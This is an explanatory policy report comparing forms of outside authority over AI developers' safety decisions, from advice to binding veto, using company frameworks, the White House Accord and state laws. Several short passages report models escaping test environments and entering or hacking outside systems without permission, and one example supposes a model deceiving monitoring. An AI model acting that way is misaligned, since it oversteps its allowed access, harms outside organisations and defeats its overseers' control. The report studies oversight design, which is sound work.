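# Degrees of Outside Authority over AI Developers' Safety Decisions, from Consultation to Veto

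## The five forms of outside authority and how to tell them apart

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. It has to judge whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems or greatly speed up AI research, and then whether to deploy it. The company normally makes both judgements itself, but outsiders can influence them in five ways: advice, notification, comply-or-explain review, conditional sign-off or binding veto. These place very different obligations on the developer, yet labels such as "independent oversight" or "external review" could describe almost any of them.

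### Who decides inside a company

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A safety framework is a company's set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and for responding when a model proves dangerous. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. Nine also include conditions under which the company would halt a deployment.

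Rules of this kind lead to two decisions. The threshold decision is whether a model has reached a level of dangerous capability that triggers extra safeguards. The deployment decision is whether to put the model into use, either by the public (release) or inside the company (internal deployment). The threshold decision usually comes first, and it matters a lot because a model found to be below the threshold is exempt from the extra safeguards.

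Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests before a deployment and compile the results into a report. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or calls for deeper study, which can include outside experts. Each risk area has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. A second report covers the safeguards, and the group then recommends deployment, more testing or different conditions.

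The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, may reject their recommendations and may decide without them. The group cannot "filibuster", as the framework puts it. The board of directors can reverse the decision. OpenAI has said that the board's safety committee receives briefings on the safety evaluations for major releases.

OpenAI made both kinds of decision within three days in September 2026. The threshold decision came on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and turned them into a working attack. In the same announcement, OpenAI found Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. The deployment decision came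 on 3 September, when the company released the model (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, so the process had some effect. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that the model had crossed it and judged that its own safeguards were good enough.

Other companies also keep the final decision in-house but assign it to different people. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, make the "ultimate determination" on deployment and development plans. At Meta, a leadership team approves a release, according to the excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Cohere's chief executive delegates the decision to its chief scientist, and at the Korean company Naver, the board or its risk committee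 decides.

### The five forms

An outside party is a person or body that the developer neither employs nor controls, such as an evaluator, an auditor, a regulator or a business partner. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is not an outside party because it is part of the company. The same is true of a board of directors, even though it can overrule a chief executive.

With *advice*, an outside party gives its view, and the developer need not follow or answer it. The independent expert opinions that OpenAI's group may seek are advice. The external review in Anthropic's policy is also advice, despite its detail. The reviewers receive an almost unredacted copy of a Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. They publish comments on its reasoning and recommend ways to lower the risk. Anthropic has not committed to adopting or answering those recommendations.

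*Notification* requires the developer to tell an outside party something by a set time, but gives that party no power over the decision. For example, California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier developers, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. A notice may prompt officials to use any powers the office has from other sources.

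In a *comply-or-explain review*, an outside party makes recommendations, and the developer must adopt them or explain why it refuses. OpenAI's internal procedure partly resembles this. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which leadership accepts or rejects, and OpenAI has committed to publishing its reasoning for major deployments. But the procedure involves no outside party and no duty to answer each recommendation. Without that duty, a company can publish a general account of why it released a model and leave out an objection it would rather not discuss.

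Under *conditional sign-off*, a decision waits until an outside party confirms that stated conditions are met. That party may refuse only if they are not. If the condition is that the developer has fixed a list of security flaws, the reviewer must sign once they are fixed, even if the reviewer thinks the model is too dangerous for other reasons. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations favour a similar arrangement, in which third parties would decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and "determine which such arguments are adequate". That condition is broad enough to leave the reviewer a good deal of discretion.

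A *binding veto* lets an outside party forbid or reverse a decision, and the developer cannot override it. Unlike a sign-off before release, it also covers models already in use, because the outside party can reverse earlier decisions.

| Form | What the developer must do | If the outsider stays silent | If the outsider objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | Release goes ahead | Release can go ahead |
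| Notification | Tell the recipient by a set time | Release goes ahead | Release can go ahead |
| Comply-or-explain review | Adopt each recommendation or give reasons | Release goes ahead | Release can go ahead once the developer has given its reasons |
| Conditional sign-off | Wait for confirmation | Release waits | Release waits until the developer meets the conditions |
| Binding veto | Obey a prohibition | Release goes ahead | Release stops, or the developer withdraws the model |

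### Placing a clause

Real clauses rarely use these names, so a reader has to identify the form from the terms. The verbs are a good place to start, because they show whether the developer must ask for a view, wait for one, or answer it. Qualifiers often decide which form applies. OpenAI will work with outside evaluators on a model's capabilities "if we deem" that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". These qualifiers make the clause an intention to take advice, and the company decides when advice is needed.

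Anthropic's policy includes a firmer duty to seek outside review, but not for every Risk Report. The company must arrange an external review, public or private, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in its governance, requests one. Otherwise, external review is mandatory only when a report covers "highly capable" models and its public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, described "highly capable" as a very high bar in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The term covers models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that accompany a dramatic acceleration of AI progress probably due to automated research. Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies.

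The default rule determines whether a release goes ahead or waits if the outside party says nothing or misses its deadline. Anthropic asks its external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report by then, and reports come out every three to six months rather than with each model, so a late review doesn't hold anything up. Anthropic has said it will try to move the review to before its board sees the report. That would make the advice more timely, but a reviewer's silence still wouldn't stop anything unless the policy also required the company to wait.

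A clause may also let someone override the outsider, and the consequences of doing so can matter more than the permission. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, but employees may request a summary of what the group recommended, so a decision to overrule it is unlikely to stay entirely private. If the developer must publish its reasons, customers, journalists and legislators can also read them. Under a binding veto, the developer cannot override the outsider, though a court or a higher official might be able to.

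The grounds on which an outside body may object vary independently of its power. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers may address the quality of the reasoning, the level of risk, the redactions and the company's conduct towards them. They can publish anything except confidential material, but they cannot block any decision. The policy also provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That reviewer does not judge outcomes, so a company that followed every step and reached a reckless decision could pass. A body with a veto might likewise have authority over only one narrow matter, such as the security of the computers that store a model.

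### What makes an arrangement binding

The remaining question is what holds the developer to the arrangement, which could be a promise, a contract, a company charter or a statute.

Most of the arrangements above rest on promises. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. According to its list of updates, an April version gave the Trust the power to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers. The board could approve a later version that removes this power, and it would have to consult the Trust but would not need its consent.

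Developers can also weaken what they promise. Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. It then moved the more ambitious measures into recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argued that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while others continue. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

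A promise still has value. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to list the differences, so breaking or weakening a commitment harms its reputation. But the developer decides whether to accept that harm. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

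A contract gives an outside party terms it can enforce. A developer might agree to give an evaluator a month with each model before release, and the evaluator could sue if the developer cut the month short. But they can also renegotiate, and an evaluator that depends on the developer for access or income may prefer that to suing. A business partner can usually control only its own conduct. Cohere's customers may run extra tests before they launch products built on its models. A customer who dislikes the results can cancel its own product but has no say over anyone else's.

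A company charter, the document that establishes a company's governing bodies and their powers, is harder to change than a policy because amending it normally requires a formal vote under corporate law. If a charter required an outside body's consent to any change in that body's powers, the chief executive could not remove those powers by rewriting a policy. The strength of this protection depends on the amendment clause. If shareholders or directors can delete the outside body's role by an ordinary vote, the charter adds little more than delay and publicity.

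A developer cannot release itself from a duty imposed by statute. Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a promise in that framework is legally binding even though the company chose the words. Companies have responded by separating their documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Two identically worded clauses can therefore differ in legal force depending on which document contains them. OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal rules, and Anthropic has called for a government power to block releases. Both proposals would use the law to impose duties that a company could not waive by changing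 its own policy.

### Why the forms are not a ladder

The forms can be roughly ranked from weak to strong, with advice at the bottom and the veto at the top, if the outsider is alert, has enough staff and objects to the release. The ranking fails when the outsider does nothing, because a release that needs sign-off then stays blocked, while one subject to a veto goes ahead.

Suppose ten models are due for release in a quarter and a regulator has the staff to examine four. The other six must wait if each release needs the regulator's sign-off, including any that are harmless, but they can go out unexamined if the regulator only has a veto. A legislature that worries mostly about missing a dangerous model therefore has reason to prefer sign-off, even though a veto sounds stronger. A legislature that worries about an agency delaying useful products has reason to prefer a veto.

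Small changes in drafting can turn one form of authority into another. If the law treats a sign-off as granted when the reviewer misses a 30-day deadline, the developer can release the model without a response, so the arrangement works like a veto on limited grounds even if the clause calls it "approval".

Some arrangements combine features of two forms. Anthropic's policy normally requires executives only to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after approving a Risk Report. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve. This works like a sign-off in that the decision waits until they approve, but the policy doesn't limit their grounds for refusal, which is closer to a veto. Whether the Trust counts as an outside party is debatable, given its place in the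 company's governance, and the board can amend the policy that gives the Trust its approval power.

The ranking can also change depending on what makes the authority binding. A veto that the developer granted and can withdraw may bind it less than a statutory duty to explain. The developer can withdraw the veto as soon as it becomes inconvenient and face some bad publicity, but it has to fulfil the statutory duty every time, and a regulator or court may be able to penalise it if it doesn't.

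### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real company. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 100 to its developer. The developer believes there is a 5% chance that the release leads to a harm costing it 1,000. The expected cost is 5% of 1,000, or 50, which is less than 100, so it releases. In general the developer releases when

value of release > (chance of harm × cost of harm) + any cost the outside arrangement adds.

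Advice can change only the developer's beliefs. Suppose an outside evaluator points out a weakness and the developer raises its estimate to 8%. The expected cost rises to 80, and the developer still releases. Advice alone would stop the release only if the evaluator persuaded the developer that the chance was above 10%.

Suppose the developer must also notify a government office. The notice gives the office no new powers, but the office might use those it already has, so the developer adds 10 for that risk. The total is 90, and the release goes ahead. Suppose instead that the evaluator recommends against release, and the developer must publicly reject the recommendation to go ahead. Embarrassment, worried customers and a weaker position in any later lawsuit add 30. The total is now 110, so the developer holds back, although nobody has forbidden the release.

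| Arrangement | Total expected cost | Release worth 100 | Release worth 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | Releases | Releases |
| Advice | 80 | Releases | Releases |
| Advice and notification | 90 | Releases | Releases |
| Comply-or-explain review | 110 | Holds back | Releases |
| Sign-off refused, or veto used | No release possible | Stopped | Stopped |

If the value of release rises to 150, perhaps because a rival is about to launch, the developer accepts the cost of 110 and publishes its reasons for refusing. Only a sign-off requirement or a veto would then stop the release. For public explanation to stop it, explaining would have to cost the developer more than 70, rather than 30. Much of the disagreement over influence without a veto is about how large this cost is, and whether it rises as fast as the value of the models.

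The developer's calculation also leaves out harm to other people, except where it costs the company through lawsuits or lost business. If the same accident cost the public 5,000, an 8% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 400, far more than the release is worth to the developer at either value.

A bad default can also block a safe release. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing harm, for an expected harm of 10, and releasing it is worth 150. If the reviewer never assesses it, the release is blocked under sign-off, but the developer can still release it under a veto.

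The same formula applies to a revocable veto. In the earlier example, the release is worth 100 to the developer, and the 8% chance of harm gives an expected loss of 80. If an outside body objects under a veto that the developer granted, the developer can withdraw the veto and lose another 15 through bad publicity. The total expected loss is then 95, which is less than 100, so the developer goes ahead with the release. Under the duty to explain, the total was 110, and the developer would not have released.

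## The case for letting developers decide with outside advice

Advice leaves both the threshold decision and the deployment decision with the company. The US government endorsed this approach in September 2026, when President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The case for it is that the company is the right body to decide, and that outsiders do the most good by improving its judgement.

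### Why the developer should decide

After months of training a model, a developer's staff know which tests it failed early on, what raised its scores and where its safeguards have broken. An outside evaluator may arrive a few weeks before release with limited tools. This difference matters most for the threshold decision, because a model's score on a dangerous task depends partly on how well the testers draw out its abilities. A team that barely knows the model may get a low score only because it used the model badly.

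Evaluation is also a young field. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An outside body with power over releases would have to rely on those methods, but the developer relies on them too. Their limits are therefore a better reason to be cautious about everyone's test results than to trust the company's.

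Giving one party the decision also makes it clear who is responsible. Suppose an outside body approves a model, and criminals then use it to shut down a hospital's network. The company can point to the approval, and the outside body can reply that it relied on the company's data. If the company alone had decided, it couldn't share the blame. The accord's signatories took this position when they declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

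Internal decisions can also be faster, because an internal panel can meet the same afternoon, while an outside reviewer may have a queue. Delay can be dangerous as well as expensive. A company that finds a flaw in a model already in use will want to replace it within hours, but if every new version needed outside approval, the flawed one would stay in use until the approval came. Lawmakers could exempt urgent fixes, but they would have to define "urgent" tightly enough that companies couldn't use the exemption for ordinary releases.

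Outside experts can fill gaps in the company's knowledge, for example about how hard it is to grow a particular virus, without having any authority over its decisions. Lacking authority may even help, because a company has less reason to hide an awkward test result from an adviser than from a reviewer who could use it to block a launch.

A developer can also have a selfish reason to seek advice. In the illustrative figures used earlier, an accident costs the developer 1,000. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that will cause one. An outside evaluator would find the flaw 60% of the time, and fixing it would cost 20. Ignoring false alarms, the review saves the developer an average of

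5% × 60% × (1,000 − 20) = 29.4.

If the review costs 10, the developer should buy it even if no law requires one.

But this depends on who pays for the accident. Suppose it costs the developer only 100 and the public 5,000. The same review saves the developer 5% × 60% × (100 − 20), or 2.4, which is less than its price of 10. The developer would skip the review even though it is well worth having for everyone else. The argument from self-interest is therefore stronger for failures that embarrass or bankrupt the company than for those that mostly hurt outsiders.

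### The White House version

The Trump administration has turned this position into policy. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

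The accord followed several failures in the companies' own controls. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models reached beyond the environment during tests. Technology executives had suggested slowing frontier development. The administration responded with a set of promises about controls and left the companies in charge of those controls.

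On 29 September, Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. The document has one page of text and one of signatures. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The more familiar name reflects an executive order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that Trump signed the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

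The companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment is whether a model behaves as its developers want) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. One such control might be an alarm that goes off when a model under test tries to reach the open internet.
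2. **An internal checking team.** Company staff make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that someone fixes any problems. They might stage an escape attempt to see whether the alarm goes off and whether anyone responds.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outside party assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended. It might repeat the staged escape or go through the records of the earlier one.
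4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also has to ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

Only the external auditor or evaluator is an outside party, since the board committee is part of the company.

The auditor examines the controls but has no say over release, and a model could be too dangerous to release even if every control works. The phrase "as intended" narrows the job further by making the company's own aims the standard. Suppose a company designs a filter to block 90% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and tests show that it does. The auditor can truthfully report that the filter works as intended, but the company still decides whether 90% is enough.

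The promise to fix problems goes beyond ordinary advice. If an auditor finds a faulty alarm and the company doesn't fix it, the company has broken its promise. But the board committee oversees the repair, and the auditor has no right to confirm that it worked. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's report or to hold a release until the alarm is fixed.

*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump described it as "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable. The signatories accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and said they would carry out the steps either way.

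Supporters of the accord disagree about whether it is enough. Basu described Sacks as treating the job as done, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg likewise said the companies didn't mean it to be "the only thing that we will ever do", as quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). So a company can sign a document based on self-policing and still think self-policing should be temporary.

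### How the accord compares with the companies' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic already had clauses on outside experts in their safety frameworks. The table shows these clauses alongside the accord. The accord also covers Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, but Microsoft did not sign it.

| Source of the promise | Who advises | On what | Duty or option | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, capability testing | Outside evaluators | What the model can do | Option: OpenAI judges whether a deployment warrants it and whether it is feasible | OpenAI's own reasoning, for major deployments |
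| OpenAI's framework, Safety Advisory Group | Outside experts | Evidence before the group | Option: the group may ask | OpenAI's own reasoning, for major deployments |
| Anthropic's policy, Risk Reports | External reviewers | The reasoning and the level of risk | Duty in some cases, otherwise an option | Reviewers' comments, except confidential material |
| White House Accord | An external auditor or evaluator | Whether controls work as intended | Voluntary promise to use one | No promise to publish; the report goes to a board committee |

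The accord commits OpenAI to an outside assessment that was previously optional, but the assessment it promises is narrower. An evaluator testing a model's capabilities could report that the model is better at hacking than OpenAI thought, which bears directly on the threshold decision. An auditor checking that the alarms work may never discover this.

Anthropic's reviewers have the broadest brief in the table because they can dispute the company's whole argument that a risk is acceptable. The company must arrange such a review only in limited cases, whereas the accord's promise of an outside assessor has no such conditions. An auditor could satisfy the accord, though, with work closer to Anthropic's yearly check on whether staff followed procedure than to a review of a Risk Report. Even the broader reviews have drawn scepticism. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks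 whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

These clauses differ in how much the adviser gets to see and whether anyone outside the company hears the advice, but none of them gives the adviser a vote on deployment.

### Advice that a company can ignore or choose

The main objection is that a company can hear a warning, understand it and release the model anyway. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company. Months after those warnings, the company's models began hacking outside systems. This weakens the argument that the developer knows best, because people inside the company did know about the risk. An outside adviser giving the same warning might have been harder to ignore, especially if free to publish, but would have had no more power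 to stop the executives from going ahead.

A company can also choose a friendly adviser, keep difficult questions out of scope, ask too late for the answer to matter or publish only the reports it likes. The accord leaves plenty of room for this. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that it names no auditors. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it also doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. So two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

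Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests the controls and issues a favourable report. If the firm helped to design those controls, it has in effect assessed its own work. Customers may also read the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even if the major risks were outside the scope. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the accord does have these gaps.

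Whether outside evaluations inform or mislead the public can depend on who chooses which reports to publish. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and any one evaluator has a 60% chance of finding it. A company that hires one evaluator gets a clean report 40% of the time. If it hires three who work separately, and publishes only the most favourable report, the public sees a clean report unless all three find the flaw. The chance that all three find it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the public sees a clean report about 78% of the time. If the company had to publish all three reports, the chance that none of them mentioned the flaw would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. The actual gap would probably be smaller, because real evaluators often use similar methods and miss the same things.

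Evaluators have proposed rules against this. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published 11 days before the accord. The letter is about evaluators who work inside a company, but its conditions would suit any outside assessor. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control over their findings. They say frontier companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find. They also want each company to use several evaluation organisations, and to let them share where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. That would make it much harder for a company to publish only the most favourable of three reports.

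Without such rules, outside assessment could do harm. A badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. For example, a company could use a narrow, favourable report to reassure customers or to argue that legislation is unnecessary.

Defenders of advice can reply that it is available now. A company can hire an evaluator without waiting for a legislature to agree on definitions or for an agency to recruit staff. Six companies signed the accord on the same day, even though their leaders disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Bad advice also does less damage than a mistaken veto, because a company can disregard the advice, while the veto can delay a useful product for months.

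Advice may also help build the profession that a stricter system would need. AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, recently began offering a joint assessment that Desai called a promising step. It combines a SOC 2 examination, a common audit of a company's information controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. A government that later wanted to require sign-off could draw on people who had already done this kind of work.

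This is a good argument for starting with advice but a weaker one for relying on advice alone, because advice is easy to adopt partly when it requires little of the developer. A thorough assessment needs access to sensitive evidence, specialists in both AI and auditing, and enough time before release for the company to act on the results. Desai warns that smaller developers could find a demanding process too expensive. The six signatories can presumably afford one, so the main drawbacks for them are more likely to be delay and unwelcome findings.

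A company could fix much of the selection problem without giving up its final say. It could name its evaluators in advance, agree on the scope with them before testing starts and let them publish every report. Outsiders would then know when the company had gone against the advice, though it could still do so, as OpenAI's executives did with warnings from their own staff.

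## The case for telling governments before and after release

Advice goes to the company that asked for it, so the people who would have to cope with an accident may hear nothing until it happens. Notification informs them directly. Its supporters argue that a government told early can repair its own computers, warn people at risk and use powers it already has, all without running a licensing system.

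To justify Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's legislature claimed in its findings that prompt incident reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" (AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a think tank, defends the law for not requiring approval before deployment. It argues that this leaves room for experiments and lets lawmakers build rules around demonstrated risks.

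Notification can also give a government time to fix problems that a veto would leave in place. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in the software that hospitals use. If a regulator blocked the model, the flaws would remain, and a rival's model might find them a few months later. A government with early access could use the model to find the flaws first and get them fixed.

### What a government can learn, and when

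Developers can give a government access to a model before release, summaries of their risk assessments, or reports of incidents.

| What the developer provides | Who receives it | When | What the recipient may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to a model | Federal agencies | Before release, if the developer agrees | Test the model, give feedback and prepare defences |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | A state office | Usually every three months | Read them and, in New York, pass them to other agencies |
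| Incident reports | A state office, or the police or a safety agency if lives are in immediate danger | Between 24 hours and 15 days after the trigger | Review them and pass them to other parts of government |

Early access gives officials the most information because they can run their own tests. With a summary, they depend on what the developer measured and how it chose to describe the results. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, but it describes a real event rather than a prediction.

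In the United States, arrangements for telling the government about a model before release are voluntary, and binding requirements apply only at release or later. No state law requires a developer to notify the government before a release. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, but they can wait until deployment to do so.

### The order of 2 June 2026

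The federal government came close to something stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems by itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the think tank CSIS, traces the White House's brief interest in reviewing models before release to that decision. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, spoke of a process in which models reach the public "after they've been proven safe". Other officials talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

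President Trump instead signed a voluntary scheme. Under Executive Order 14409, published as White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Officials develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
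3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from the public release. If partners then have the model for a month, the government could have it for two months before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offers two days of access also meets the scheme's terms.

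The order lets the NSA's director, rather than the company, decide whether a model is "covered". This has little effect, because the developer chooses whether to ask for that decision and has no duty to add safeguards or delay release if the model is covered. The tests also concern only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never meet the definition.

The order bars using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* recounts that the White House added on social media that it wasn't overseeing AI models, because oversight would chill free speech and innovation. But officials keep their powers under other laws, and ten days later the government used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models.

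Other parts of the order direct officials to act on what they learn. They must set up a clearinghouse, which companies can choose to join, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. The Department of Homeland Security must also help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is the best case for notification, because the warning leads to repairs without anyone needing the power to stop the release.

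Whether 30 days is enough depends on how fast the repairs go. Roughly,

days of exposure = testing time + repair time − days of notice.

Suppose officials need 10 days to find the flaws in a hospital system, hospitals need another 40 to install the repairs, and the public gets the model as soon as the notice period ends. With no notice, criminals could use the model against unrepaired systems for 50 days. Thirty days of notice would cut that to 20. The May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, which would have been enough to finish the repairs before release. These figures assume that officials start at once. If the model sits in a queue for all 30 days, the hospitals are still exposed for 50 days.

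### Testing agreements with government institutes

Developers also give governments early access under separate agreements. In the US, the main recipient is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

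By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models still unavailable to the public. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST, says that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. This makes the tests more informative, because if a model with its safeguards on refuses to write an attack, testers learn that the refusal works but not whether the model could have written one. Testers from across government can take part, some of the work can happen in classified settings, and a group of officials from several agencies provides regular feedback.

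The agreements also let CAISI assess models after deployment, but they don't require its approval for a release. NIST says they are intended to produce shared information, "voluntary product improvements" and a better understanding of AI within government. The figure of 40 evaluations shows that developers do hand over their models, but not how often a result led a company to change a model or postpone a launch. Participation is voluntary, though OpenAI has proposed making evaluation by CAISI mandatory.

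The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models before release, with developers' consent. In late 2024 it and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Like CAISI, it can tell a developer what it found but can't forbid the release.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have made some kinds of notification a legal duty. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

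All three laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they deploy a new model. The table draws on California's statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

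| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule that the agency accepts |
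| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No duty | No duty | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
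| Developers pay the running costs | No | Yes | Yes |

The deadlines differ by more than 12 days because they start at different moments. Suppose a developer sees signs on day 1 that a model has deceived the company's monitoring in a dangerous way, and confirms it on day 11. If the signs are strong enough to support a reasonable belief, New York and Illinois require a report by day 4. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so the report could come as late as day 26. Hochul had proposed California's terms, but New York legislators held out for the shorter deadline and the earlier trigger, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). With earlier reporting, some reports will be false alarms, which officials have to sort from the real ones.

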